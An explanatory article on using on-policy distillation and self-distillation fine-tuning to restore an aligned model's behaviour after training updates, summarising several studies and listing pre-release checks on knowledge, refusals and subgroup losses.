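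Noise from the batches explains this. An SFT step raises the probability of the replies in its batch. These changes cancel out over all possible replies but not within any one batch, so the weights move slightly. The saved replies then no longer come from the current model, so the training is off-policy. On average the data still pulls the model back towards its starting point, but each new batch adds noise. A lower learning rate reduces that noise, which fits the partial recovery in the mixing experiments.

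In on-policy distillation, this noise disappears as the student approaches the teacher. A token's score is exactly zero when both models give it the same probability, so once they agree on every token, even a small or unusual batch doesn't change the weights.

### A model as its own teacher

Distilling from the aligned checkpoint repairs damage after an update. Shenfeld and colleagues try to avoid the damage in the first place with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which learns from example replies without imitating them word for word. The student receives only the prompt $x$. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also contains an example reply $c$ and a request to answer in its own way. The student writes a reply, and training lowers

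$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The researchers found that forward KL at each token worked better than this reverse form in practice. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

The method depends on a teacher that answers correctly but still writes like the original model. On a test of software tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the correct call in 42% of cases without an example and 100% with one. With the example in its prompt, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT.

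To test how well a model learns new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. They also generated questions and answers about the articles. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts but did not name the event.

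| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91 | 100 |

The 9% result gives owners reason for caution about training on raw documents alone, although the question-and-answer data was about five times as long as the articles and closer in form to the test. Comparing SDFT with SFT is fairer, and SDFT did clearly better, especially on indirect questions. In separate tests of new skills, SDFT was the only method that improved the target task without a significant loss on the general benchmarks.

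SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. Some student models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" even when there was no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens fixed this, but Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on those tokens, so anyone who uses the fix should check refusals carefully.

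### Where self-distillation falls short

Later studies have qualified these results. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 training runs on two chat models and five tasks. At the same level of learning, most versions of self-distillation preserved more general ability than SFT. But models learned the most with SFT in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, while their scores on general benchmarks fell by 3 to 21 points.

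Two of their tasks, including arithmetic in base nine, contradicted what the models already did. On these tasks, accuracy was a median of eight points higher when the teacher wrote the training replies than when the student did. On the other tasks, who wrote them made little difference. A student that nearly always answers in base ten produces few replies from which it could learn base nine. On-policy text therefore has a disadvantage when an owner wants to replace an old behaviour.

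A teacher that follows the student can also pass the student's errors back to it. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, using SDPO, a close relative of SDFT. With a frozen teacher, accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.4% after the first stage to 34.4% at the end, barely above the 32.7% before training. Tool use ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO learned more slowly at first, but by the end it scored higher than the original model in every category.

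Self-distillation can also weaken models that reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher complete solutions to mathematics problems. All five reasoning models trained this way got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Because the teacher already had the solution, it gave low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which models use when reconsidering their approach. The trained models wrote shorter replies and used fewer of these words.

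Most of these failures come from teachers that have extra information or that change during training. The aligned checkpoint, used as the teacher for a repair, has neither problem. In one experiment by Kaur and colleagues, distillation from a larger model without the solution in its prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher's prompt included the solution, the score fell to 35.0%.

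### What a teacher cannot supply

Distillation from the aligned checkpoint can't make a model better behaved than that checkpoint. A perfect copy of Ministral-8B, for example, would still comply with about a quarter of harmful requests.

A student can pick up faults that the teacher acquired in later training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B's base model on mathematics with either SFT or reinforcement learning, then used each as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The SFT teacher had lost 2.8 points on general tests, and its student lost 4.1. The teacher trained by reinforcement learning had gained 0.8 points, as did its student. Both students learned from their own replies, so training on on-policy text didn't prevent the SFT teacher's student from losing general ability.

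Distilling from a stronger teacher can still weaken a model's general abilities. When Xu and colleagues used the base version of Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen2.5-7B, the student lost 2.7 points on general tests, even though the teacher scored higher on them than the student did. The student lost only 0.2 points when the teacher was a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by reinforcement learning. These were base models learning mathematics, but the result suggests using the model's own earlier checkpoint as the teacher instead of a larger model from another family.

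Evidence on refusals is missing because IFEval doesn't test them, and neither Thinking Machines nor Shenfeld and colleagues report a test that does. An owner who wants to restore refusals should include harmful requests among the distillation prompts. If the student begins its reply to a harmful request with a word to which it assigns 60% probability and the teacher assigns 0.5%, that word scores −4.8, so the method should work in principle. The student may learn much less from later tokens, because even the aligned teacher may assign them high probability once the reply has begun to comply.

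### Checks before release

The owner should compare the aligned checkpoint with the exact weights planned for release, using the same prompts, chat format and sampling settings. Another test between the update and the repair shows which step caused a problem.

The owner should first test the new knowledge, using indirect questions and wording that differs from the training data. For instruction following, the owner should choose one of IFEval's four scores and use it throughout. People or a judge model should also compare complete conversations from the old and new models for tone, clarifying questions and usefulness.

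Refusal tests need two sets of prompts. One should contain plainly harmful requests, phrased as questions and as instructions, in every language the model will support. The other should contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check whether the model now refuses too much. Small sets can miss rare failures. A model that complies with none of 288 harmful requests could still comply with about 1% of similar ones.

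Averages can hide losses that matter to particular users. After each of the three capability tasks that Ung and colleagues tried, their model lost the most accuracy at recognising toxic statements about Muslims, in one case ten points more than the average loss. Bhandari and colleagues found a case in which the average preference barely changed while 47.5% of reply pairs improved and most of the others got worse. The owner should therefore break results down by topic and group, and read the replies to prompts that only the old model handled well.

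A reasoning model needs testing at the reply length it will have in use. The models that Kaur and colleagues trained matched or beat the originals when replies were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and did worse mainly when the limit was 32,000 or more, so a test with short replies would have missed the losses.

A retrained model needs all these tests again, even if the data and settings are the same, because Cao and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change harmful compliance considerably. The owner should also keep the aligned checkpoint, both as a fallback and as the teacher for the next repair.
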